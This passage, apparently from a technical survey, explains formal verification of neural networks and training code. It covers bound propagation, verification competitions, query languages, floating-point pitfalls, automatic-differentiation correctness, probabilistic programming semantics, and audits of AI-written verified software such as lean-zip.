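A better description tracks how the values are related. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a matrix times a list of unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × e1 and x2 is 0.5 + 0.5 × e2, so their difference d = x1 − x2 is 0.5 × e1 − 0.5 × e2, which lies between −1 and 1.

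ReLU is not linear, so its result needs a new unknown. For d between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) always lies between d/2 and d/2 + 1/2, and the same holds for −d:

```
ReLU(d)    =  d/2 + 1/4 + e3/4
ReLU(−d)   = −d/2 + 1/4 + e4/4
y          =  1/2 + e3/4 + e4/4
```

The terms with d cancel, and y lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range.

CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, also bounds each ReLU between two lines. The lower line can be α times the ReLU's input for any α from 0 to 1, and the choice of α affects what the verifier can prove. Suppose the goal is to prove that y ≥ x1 − x2. With slope 1/2 for both ReLUs, the lower bounds add up to 0, which is not enough because x1 − x2 can be 1. With slope 1 for the first and 0 for the second, they add up to x1 − x2, which proves the claim. α-CROWN refines the method by using gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

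George and colleagues compared such bounds on 30 queries about a network that recognises handwritten digits. Intervals proved none of them, CROWN proved 6, and an α-CROWN program outside Lean found bounds sufficient for 13.

### Case splitting

Intervals alone give the exact maximum of the example if the verifier considers two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y ≤ 1 in both cases.

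The verifier can also split the inputs. Halving each input's range gives four smaller boxes, and the interval bound on y is 1 in each. With thousands of pixels, however, halving every range would create too many boxes, so PyRAT, a French verifier, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

A branch-and-bound verifier computes bounds for the whole problem, splits the problem if the bounds are too loose, and repeats this for each part. In the worst case, a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, the bounds settle most cases before the verifier has to check them one by one.

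*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two properties researchers use to classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval analysis without splitting is sound but incomplete. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete but unsound. Branch and bound for ReLU networks can be both sound and complete, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

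Training can make a network easier to verify, usually at some cost in accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier proved 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 in each colour value. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

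### What a query means

The competition uses a network file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and a query file in a language called VNN-LIB.

ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define one for part of the format, but in 2026 the definition still had no release date. As Manino and colleagues point out, ONNX also doesn't fix the order of arithmetic operations, so the same file can give different results on different platforms.

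*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes similar faults in the first version of the query language. That version had no exact syntax, so developers built verifiers that accepted incompatible variants. It had no types to show whether a query was about real numbers or 32-bit floats, and no semantics to define what a query meant mathematically. Each query was also limited to one network, with one input and one output.

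People got around these limits by changing the networks. One VNN-COMP benchmark compares a network's output with a formula involving the network's input. The query language couldn't express this comparison, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the input to the output, which means the verifier checks a different network from the one in use.

In the new version, a query for y ≤ 1.5 in the example looks like this, after a line that gives the version:

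```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The query describes a counterexample, just as an SMT solver receives the negation of the property to be proved. The query means that some input makes all the assertions true. If no such input exists, y ≤ 1.5 holds throughout the box. Contradictory limits on the box would make any property appear proved, as a contradictory precondition would.

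Roy and colleagues still had to define what f computes without a semantics for ONNX. They use a network theory, which lists what any network format must supply: its number types, its typing rules, and the function that each network file denotes. They define VNN-LIB for an arbitrary network theory, so a new version of ONNX needs a new theory but no change to the query language.

Many verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, although computers run them with floating-point numbers. A query with the type float32 applies to the floating-point computation. An author who writes real instead accepts the real-number approximation, and so accepts that the answer might be wrong for the running network.

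A query can now also declare several networks, for example to compare a network with a compressed copy. Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, which checks that the syntax, types and semantics fit together. This doesn't prove any verifier correct, and someone still has to write the network theory for ONNX. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 already had a version in the new language.

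### Real numbers and floats

The expression (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1 in real arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. These floats have 24 significant binary digits, and 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 needs 25, so the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216 before subtracting. Reordering the expression as (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 again. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

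An attacker can exploit this difference. Suppose f is a harmless network and someone builds another one around it:

```
t = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴
y = f(x) + 1000 × (1 − t)
```

Over the real numbers, t is 1 and y equals f(x), so every property of f also holds for y. On a machine that computes with 32-bit floats in this order, t is 0 and y is 1,000 too large.

Careful rounding in the verifier helps only if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the machine. A verifier that uses 32-bit intervals and rounds their ends outwards gets [0, 2] for t, which includes the machine's 0. If it uses 64-bit numbers or the other order, it gets exactly 1 and misses the machine's 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the team tested, including ones that bound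 the real-valued output correctly.

They also describe two earlier attacks. Jia and Rinard exploited rounding differences between a verifier and the running network, and Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside the solver that a verifier relied on. All these attacks are deliberate, so they matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. An honestly trained network is at risk mainly when its output lies close to the limit in the query.

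In VNN-COMP, one verifier could prove a property in such borderline cases while another refuted it, and both could count as correct, because the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the query only within a small tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another verifier's proof only if it satisfies the query with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points but does not refute the proof. The rule makes the verdicts reproducible, but running the network in another environment could still give a different verdict.

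### Verifying the code bit by bit

The direct remedy is to verify the code that runs, including the exact arithmetic it uses. Manino and colleagues tested how well existing tools do this. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program is labelled with whether it satisfies its property.

One program concerns SoftSign, the activation function x / (1 + |x|). It never decreases on the real numbers, but it does in 32-bit floats:

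| x | SoftSign(x) in 32-bit floats |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| about 15.000003 | about 0.93749994 |

For functions this small, the researchers could establish the right answer by trying all possible floats.

Eight general-purpose verifiers for C, mostly in their 2024 versions, had up to 15 minutes per program. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct verdicts, but it also reported 121 errors that don't exist. ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong verdicts.

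Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the programs with a single layer, but only 3% of those with networks from reinforcement learning, which have at most a few hundred neurons. Mathematical functions such as the exponential were also a problem, because C leaves their exact results to the implementation. When the researchers supplied the code of these functions, CBMC's wrong verdicts on the affected programs almost disappeared.

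The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters in networks that weren't designed to make it matter. Manino and colleagues translated 208 queries for which real-valued verifiers had found counterexamples. In all but two, a counterexample also worked in the C program. This suggests that rounding rarely invalidates counterexamples, but it can't show how many properties proved for the real numbers fail in floating-point arithmetic.

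### One definition for running and proving

In TorchLean, a user defines a network once in Lean, as a graph of operations, and the framework can interpret the same graph over real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals. The user therefore doesn't have to export the network to another format for verification. TorchLean also defines its model of 32-bit floats in Lean, so users can prove theorems about rounding.

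External programs can search for tight bounds, and a checker in Lean then tests those bounds against the graph. Axon handles its optimisations in the same way. A simple digit classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and George and colleagues proved it robust on 318 of the 360. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

The guarantee is limited because fast runs use GPU code that Lean hasn't verified, and some of the bound checks use Lean's built-in floats, which are opaque to its kernel. The exact model of floats removes the need to trust the built-in ones, but it is much slower. One stage of refining a controller took about 20 minutes with the exact model, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

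### How large the verified networks are

Thirteen verifiers took part in VNN-COMP 2026, with 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The networks vary widely in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keep a drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
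| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. Parameter counts also make the verifiers look more capable than they are, because some of the queries about VGGNet16 vary only one pixel. The transformers are a better comparison because they have the same basic design as language models, but they have only two or three layers, use a simplified form of normalisation, and label only about 60% of images correctly.

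The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the main track. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in this track, so the figure doesn't predict success on an arbitrary network. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 queries, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, sometimes because a counterexample was missing. Wrong proofs are hard to detect, because the true answer is usually unknown unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

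A proof about a network that processes language may not cover every paraphrase of a sentence, and faster verifiers won't solve this problem. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in that box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

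### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove far more than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

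Small control problems already have this form. In LSNC-ReLU, the specification is that the controller keeps the drone stable. The proof uses a function of the drone's state whose value must fall over time, like the quantity that falls on each pass of a loop in a termination proof. The world model is another small network, trained to approximate the drone's physics. If it is inaccurate, the theorem may not hold for the real drone.

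Dickson (2024) makes this objection to the whole programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a model of the world accurate enough to make a proof informative about the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases. Writing the specification is just as difficult. "Cause no serious harm" is no easier to express as a formula than "this image shows a stop sign", and a mistake in it could matter far more.

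The framework's guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model, which need not predict everything. Where knowledge is poor, the model can allow a range of outcomes, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler system if events leave that range. Engineers already work this way with machines whose physics they can measure. Another option is to have a large model write a small controller or an ordinary program, and to verify that instead of the large model.

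These replies are convincing for drones, power grids and software, where people can measure a model's errors or already know the rules. They are much weaker for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because no one can predict within useful limits how its users will react.

By 2026, the three parts had advanced very unevenly. Language models had made proofs about code much easier to produce, and so helped the verifier, as the work on libsignal shows. There had been no comparable success with world models and specifications for open-ended systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple has directed a programme based on these ideas, also funds work on narrower problems, and one of its grants supported NeuroCodeBench 2.0.

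## Checking the programs that train models

A neural network's parameters are set by a training program. The program starts with arbitrary values, computes a loss that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and changes each parameter a little to reduce the loss. It chooses the direction of each change using the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Many training programs also draw random numbers, in which case the loss to reduce is an average over all possible draws.

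Mistakes in this code are easy to miss, because a wrong gradient may slow training without stopping it. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) points out that noisy data, rounding or a poor choice of model can have the same effect, so developers tend to suspect those first. In one case it cites, developers of the Theano framework ran experiments and compared other systems before deciding that a diverging loss was probably due to a bug, and they had not yet found its cause.

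### Forward and reverse mode

Automatic differentiation turns a program that computes a function into one that also computes its slopes. Take the program u := x × w; y := u + x, with x = 2 and w = 3, so that y is 8. Forward mode gives every variable a partner that holds its slope:

```
u := x × w;    u' := x × w' + x' × w;
y := u + x;    y' := u' + x'
```

Starting with x' = 1 and w' = 0 gives y' = 4, the slope with respect to x. A second run, with x' = 0 and w' = 1, gives y' = 2, the slope with respect to w. Each parameter needs its own run, so a network with a billion parameters would need a billion runs.

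Reverse mode runs the original program once, keeps the values, and then works backwards. Here gx is the slope of y with respect to x, and likewise for the other variables:

```
gy := 1;
gu := gy;              gx := gy;             from y := u + x
gx := gx + gu × w;     gw := gu × x          from u := x × w
```

This gives both slopes, gx = 4 and gw = 2, in one backward pass. The program uses x twice, so the two contributions to gx must be added. If the last line overwrote gx, gx would be 3. *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* (Abadi and Plotkin, 2019) explains that machine learning systems generally rely on reverse mode because the loss is a single number that depends on very many parameters.

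The transformation is correct if, for every program P, the slopes that the new program computes are the derivative of ⟦P⟧, the function that P denotes. Huot, Staton and Vákár (2020) prove this for forward mode in *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing*, using an invariant. If the inputs vary smoothly with time and each input's partner holds that input's rate of change, then every variable's partner holds that variable's rate of change. For u := x × w, this follows from the product rule.

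Huot and colleagues' language also has functions that take functions as arguments, such as one that builds a layer from many copies of a neuron. Standard calculus has no derivative for such a function. The proof therefore uses a logical relation, as the adequacy proof for PCF did. A transformed function is correct if it takes correct pairs to correct pairs. Function types get their meaning from diffeological spaces. A diffeological space is a set with a chosen collection of curves, and a function between two such spaces is smooth if it takes chosen curves to chosen curves. The theorem applies to whole programs whose inputs and outputs are ordinary data, and it requires every basic operation to be smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order.

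### A slope of 0 where the answer is 1

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is not smooth. Its slope is 0 to the left of z = 0 and 1 to the right, and at 0 it has no slope. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used frameworks, return 0 there. This convention can give a wrong answer even for a function that has a slope everywhere:

```
f(x)  = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
f'(x) = ReLU'(x) + ReLU'(−x)      by the chain rule
```

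For positive x, f(x) is x − 0, and for negative x it is 0 − (−x), so f(x) = x everywhere and the true slope is always 1. When x isn't 0, one of the two terms in the second line is 1 and the other is 0, which gives the correct slope. At x = 0 both terms are 0, so automatic differentiation returns 0 instead of 1.

No choice of value for ReLU'(0) gives the correct slope for every program. If ReLU'(0) is set to c, the computed slope of f at 0 is 2c, which equals the correct slope of 1 only when c = 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and its computed slope at 0 is c² + c, which is 3/4 when c = 1/2.

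The computed slope therefore depends on the program's code as well as on the function it denotes. An optimiser may normally swap two pieces of code with equal denotations, but replacing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x changes the result if a later step differentiates the program. Branches cause the same problem. Abadi and Plotkin's example, "if x = 0 then 0 else x", also equals x, but at x = 0 a system that differentiates only the branch it took differentiates the constant 0 and returns a slope of 0 instead of 1.

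### How much damage the kinks can do

Abadi and Plotkin define a language with conditionals, recursion and a command for reverse-mode differentiation. Like PyTorch, its operational semantics runs the function, records the operations on the path taken, and differentiates that record. Its denotational semantics interprets programs as partial functions that are smooth wherever they are defined. Abadi and Plotkin prove that the two semantics agree, so every derivative the language computes is correct. This requires a comparison such as x < 0 to have no result when x = 0, which leaves ReLU undefined there. They leave open how well their semantics describes real programs, which do evaluate ReLU at 0.

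*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows that kinks can't safely be ignored just because they have measure zero, a common justification. Measure zero means that a random point from a continuous range hits a kink with probability zero. But if f(x) = 1/2 for every x, and g has its only kink at 1/2, then g(f(x)) evaluates g at its kink every time. The paper also constructs two continuous functions, each with a slope almost everywhere, whose composition has no slope on a set of measure 1/2.

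Their theorem needs a stronger condition. The inputs of each basic operation must divide into at most countably many pieces, with an analytic formula on each piece and boundaries defined by analytic functions. A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point. If the system differentiates those formulas and combines the results by the chain rule, the computed derivative is correct except on a set of measure zero. The theorem covers programs with conditionals but no loops, and practically every operation in use has suitable pieces. ReLU'(0) may be any number, because the point 0 can be a piece of its own.

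The frameworks don't always meet the condition on slopes. PyTorch and TensorFlow return infinity for the slope of the square root at 0. The function sqrt(x × 0) is always 0, but for every x the chain rule multiplies infinity by 0 and gives NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined number.

Errors confined to a set of measure zero can still occur at every number a computer can represent, because there are only finitely many such numbers and any finite set has measure zero. If a computer had only the numbers −1, 0 and 1, we could shift three copies of f so that each had its kink at a different one of these numbers, then average them. The average would still equal x, but its computed slope would be 2/3 instead of 1 at all three numbers. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives a similar construction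 for any finite set of numbers.

Neural networks are better behaved. Lee, Park and Aiken consider layers that apply an analytic function and then a continuous activation function made of analytic pieces. If every neuron also has its own bias, a parameter that it adds before the activation, three results hold:

- Wherever the network has a derivative with respect to its parameters, automatic differentiation computes it exactly.
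- The share of parameter settings at which the network has no derivative is at most the number of kinks in all its activations, divided by the number of machine numbers.
- At those settings, the result is still a limit of true derivatives at nearby points, provided the convention at each kink is such a limit, as 0 and 1 are for ReLU.

The bound holds because, once all the other parameters are fixed, at most one value of a neuron's bias puts it exactly on a given kink. For a million ReLUs and 32-bit parameters, the share is at most about 0.02%. With 16-bit parameters, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The first result doesn't apply to the function f, which has no biases. It usually doesn't apply to convolutional layers either, because they share each bias among many outputs, but a similar bound limits how often their gradients can be wrong.

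Hitting a kink is not rare in practice. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) cites an experiment in which ReLU networks with random weights hit one with positive probability. This can happen when every neuron in a layer outputs 0, because the next layer's ReLUs then receive an input of exactly 0 if that layer has no biases. It is usually harmless, because the earlier layer's slopes are also 0 and cancel whatever slope the convention assigns at the kink. In *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation*, Baumgärtner and Bethke (2024) prove that any standard tool is adequate for training dense ReLU networks with a stochastic form of gradient descent.

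These theorems assume exact arithmetic. With rounding, two programs for the same function can produce different gradients even where the function has no kink, as *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) notes.

### Programs that draw random numbers

Suppose we add a command x := flip to the small language, which sets x to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dexter Kozen's *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (1981) treats a command in such a language as a map from probability distributions over states to distributions over states, rather than a function from states to states. A sequence still composes two maps. An "if" splits the distribution into the part where the condition is true and the part where it is false, sends each through its own branch, and adds the results. A loop is again a least fixed point, and any probability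 missing from its result is the probability that it runs forever.

Statistical programs also need to take account of data. The command "observe B" discards the states in which B is false, and the remaining probabilities are then scaled up to add to 1. For x := flip; y := flip; observe x + y ≥ 1, the distributions are:

| x, y | After both flips | After observing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
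| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The observation raises the probability that x = 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. A loop that flips both coins again until at least one is 1 produces the same distribution. Each of the three possible results has a probability of 1/4 of ending the loop on the first pass, 1/16 on the second, 1/64 on the third and so on, for a total of 1/3. Under this semantics, repeated sampling therefore correctly implements "observe" here.

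Programs can also draw whole functions at random. To fit a line to data, a program might draw a slope w and an intercept b and return the function that takes x to w × x + b. Standard probability theory gives probabilities only to chosen, "measurable" sets. For functions on the real numbers, no choice of these sets guarantees that applying a random function to a random number is a measurable operation, so the result may have no distribution.

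*A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) solves this with quasi-Borel spaces, which resemble diffeological spaces. Instead of curves, each space has a chosen collection of random elements, functions that turn a random real number into a member of the space. A map between spaces must take random elements to random elements. The maps between two quasi-Borel spaces also form a quasi-Borel space. According to *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020), probability theory is unchanged on ordinary spaces such as the real numbers.

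### An objective that doesn't exist

*Pyro* (Bingham, 2018) presents a language of the same name, built on Python and PyTorch, that uses gradients to learn from data. The user writes a model, which describes how the data arise, and a guide, which is a simpler program with adjustable parameters. Pyro adjusts these parameters until the guide's draws approximate what the model implies about the unknown quantities, given the data. It measures the mismatch by averaging log(guide's density / model's density) over the guide's draws.

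Suppose the model draws a width uniformly between 0 and 10 and the guide draws it from a normal distribution. The guide can produce negative widths, which have density 0 under the model, so the average is infinite. Every normal distribution has this problem, so no setting of the guide's parameters is better than any other. But the program may appear to work, because most draws fall between 0 and 10 and give finite numbers.

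In *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), Lee, Yu, Rival and Yang used denotational semantics to find the conditions under which stochastic variational inference makes sense. They also built an analyser that checks whether a Pyro model and guide can produce the same values. On eight pairs from Pyro's website, it found a bug in one and a non-standard use of the inference engine in another, and confirmed that the other six met this condition.

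### Certigrad

Random draws also complicate differentiation. Let z come from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let the loss be z². The average loss is θ² + 1, with slope 2θ. A program that treats the drawn z as a fixed number gets a slope of 0. If it draws e with mean 0 and sets z := θ + e, the slope of (θ + e)² is 2 × (θ + e), which averages 2θ. Such a gradient is called unbiased because its average is correct, even though individual samples are noisy.

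In 2017, Selsam and colleagues wrote Certigrad, a training system in Lean, and proved that its gradients are unbiased. The theorem covers any graph of operations, including random ones, provided that the necessary derivatives exist for every random draw, the averages exist, and the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes. The last condition fails if, for example, u is uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss is 1 when u < θ and 0 otherwise. For θ between 0 and 1, the average loss is θ, so its slope is 1, but the slope is 0 for almost every draw, so the average of the slopes is 0.

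The researchers found some of these conditions only when the proof failed without them, and they also found two errors in their code through the proof. In their small demonstration, a program meant to compute the slope of log(1 + eˣ) mistakenly returns 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the correctness theorem to the false equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), whose right-hand side is what the program should return.

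Certigrad trained a model of handwritten digits as well as TensorFlow did and took 7% longer. The proof is about real numbers, but the training run used floating-point numbers and an unverified matrix library. Selsam and colleagues also assumed basic facts about derivatives and integrals as axioms, which is risky because an axiom like x/x = 1 for every x, including 0, would be enough to prove 0 = 1.

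### Proofs since Certigrad

Lean's mathematical library now contains proofs of many such facts. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) combines them into a command that returns a function's derivative, the inputs for which it is valid, and a proof. For log(3/x), the command returns −1/x, valid when x ≠ 0. It differentiated all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. It handles only functions of one variable.

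TorchLean, the Lean framework from the previous section, covers whole networks. George and colleagues prove that reverse mode computes the correct gradient for any well-typed graph over the real numbers, as long as each operation's slope rule is correct. Adding a new operation therefore requires proving only that operation's rule. ReLU needs an extra condition at 0.

Before a graph runs, machine learning compilers rewrite it to make it faster, for example by removing two transpositions that cancel. Other work checks the rules for these rewrites, which must hold for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. *TensorRight* (2025) proves for each rule that checking up to some number of dimensions is enough, then passes those cases to an SMT solver. It verified 115 of 175 rules in full generality, whereas the closest earlier automatic tool could express only 18.

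Large models train on many processors at once, which requires splitting the computation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for splitting the computation is mathematically equivalent to the original model. Mathematical equivalence ignores rounding, but results in *AutoParallel* (2026) show roughly how much rounding matters. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice and changed only how they split the work, the losses near the end differed by 0.82% on average. Losses under AutoParallel's automatically generated plan differed from the baseline by 0.80%. This is consistent with a correct plan, but comparing losses could not expose a bug whose effect is smaller than the differences caused by rounding.

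### What tests still find

No proof covers a complete production system for training large models, so companies rely on tests. Google's XLA compiler for its TPU chips has nearly 200,000 test cases, but Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report in *XLA from the Trenches* that it still sometimes produced wrong numbers without raising an error. Google already compiled important operations in many ways to find the fastest version. The team began comparing these versions' outputs with those of the default version, and had AI agents write further tests and propose fixes for people to review. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review.

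Some apparent bugs were faults in the tests. For example, some generated programs started a sum from a number other than 0. XLA's rules don't allow this, because a compiler that splits a sum into parts may add the starting value to each part. As with Csmith and undefined behaviour in C, the testers needed the language's semantics to tell a compiler bug from an invalid program.

Plumbline, a system from Amazon, tests everything from the training data to the finished model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems, including 32 that caused no visible error, across three frameworks and five models. Several of the system's checks use cases with a known answer. For example, a training step with a learning rate of 0 should change nothing, so the exported parameters must match the originals bit for bit. Plumbline also fills every parameter with NaN before loading a model,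 which reveals any that the loader skips.

Gradients have no such exact answer because of rounding. Plumbline compares the gradients from one training step with those from a slower reference implementation and reports a failure if they differ by more than four times the measured noise. The check misses smaller errors. It also misses any bug in the model's published code if the framework and the reference both use that code, because both results are then wrong in the same way.

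## Judging what a claim of verification covers

Suppose a developer offers a compression program and calls it "formally verified". To find out what that covers, a user can ask five questions, in this order:

1. What is the theorem? Read the formal statement and every definition it uses, then put it into plain words.
2. What is the theorem about? It may be the binary that runs, its source code, or a separate model of the program.
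3. Which semantics does it assume? Look for what the semantics leaves out, such as overflow, lack of memory or other threads.
4. What checked the proof? Note the checker, its version and the axioms the proof uses.
5. Which parts of the program have no proof?

If the theorem states the wrong thing, the other four answers hardly matter.

### An audit of lean-zip

Many programs use the C library zlib to compress data. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had AI agents rewrite zlib in Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the process in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, called lean-zip, and ran zlib's existing tests on it. Claude then stated and proved theorems with minimal human guidance.

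The main theorem is that compressing any array of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original array. The size limit comes from the proof rather than from compression. The proof uses fuel, a bound on the number of steps, and Claude chose a limit that was sufficient to finish it.

On its own, this theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. It places no requirement on what the decompressor does with a damaged or hostile file, because such a file didn't come from the compressor. The five answers are:

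| Question | Answer for lean-zip's main theorem |
|---|---|
| Theorem | Decompression reverses compression for inputs under 1 GiB |
| Subject | Two Lean functions on byte arrays |
| Semantics | Lean's logic, in which memory never runs out |
| Checker | Lean's kernel |
| No proof | The archive parser, Lean's compiler, and Lean's runtime, which manages memory and files |

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't assume the code was free of bugs, and told the agent to look for vulnerabilities. Sixteen fuzzers executed the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. They found two bugs, but no memory fault in the C code that Lean had generated from lean-zip.

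One was in Lean's runtime, which requests 24 + n bytes of memory to store an array of n bytes. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads its data into a block of 23 bytes and can write past the end. This is an integer overflow, the same mistake as in the binary search midpoint. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger it, and the bug affected every Lean 4 program that allocates byte arrays.

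The other bug was in the archive parser, which no theorem covers. The parser reads a size from the ZIP file's header and requests that much memory without checking the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

Both bugs are in parts listed in the last row of the table. Similarly, Csmith found wrong code only from the unproved parts of CompCert. The clean result for the rest is impressive, but the theorem is only part of the reason for it. Fuzzers mostly supply damaged files, which the theorem doesn't cover, and Lean itself prevents most memory errors. Even the unproved parser had no memory fault in its own code.

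### When the model is not the code

Many claims of verification are about a model that a person or an AI system wrote after reading the code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write such models in TLA+, a language that describes a concurrent or distributed system as a set of states and permitted steps. It covers eleven real systems, including Etcd and ZooKeeper, which help groups of servers agree on shared data.

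To measure conformance, the researchers run the real system and record what it does. In the newer version of the test, each record consists of an action and the states before and after it. A tool then checks whether the TLA+ model allows that change. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the team reports that recent language models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance. When the team asked Claude for a model of Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the paper on Raft, the algorithm that Etcd implements.

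Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper shows two ways to go wrong. During an election, a real server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others, while the model keeps them all:

| Server B sends | Real server has | Model has |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for 1 | B: 1 | B: 1 |
| Vote for 2 | B: 2 | B: 1 and B: 2 |

The model therefore reaches states that the real system can't, and misses some that it does reach. For example, when a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real code moves to round 2 and processes the message. The model doesn't process it because the message's round is later than the server's. Extra states can produce false alarms, but missing states are more dangerous for a proof because it can't detect bugs in them.

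Agents do much better when they correct their models after comparing them with the code. The team's own agent, Specula, gets a perfect score for conformance on the eleven systems. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent found 62 bugs, compared with 2 and 3 for two simpler agents. A perfect score covers only what the system did while the researchers were recording. In one run, one way of acquiring a lock never occurred, so the test could not assess it.

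An inaccurate model can still be useful for finding bugs, because a developer can confirm each one in the real code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an Anthropic developer who had Claude formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes. But if the search finds no bugs, that result is only as reliable as the model is accurate.

### Translating source code mechanically

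Tolmach and Klaus prefer to generate the model with a translator that has a fixed rule for each language construct. Someone can prove each rule correct separately, and fixing a faulty rule fixes every translation that used it. With a language model, each translation is a new interpretation of the code.

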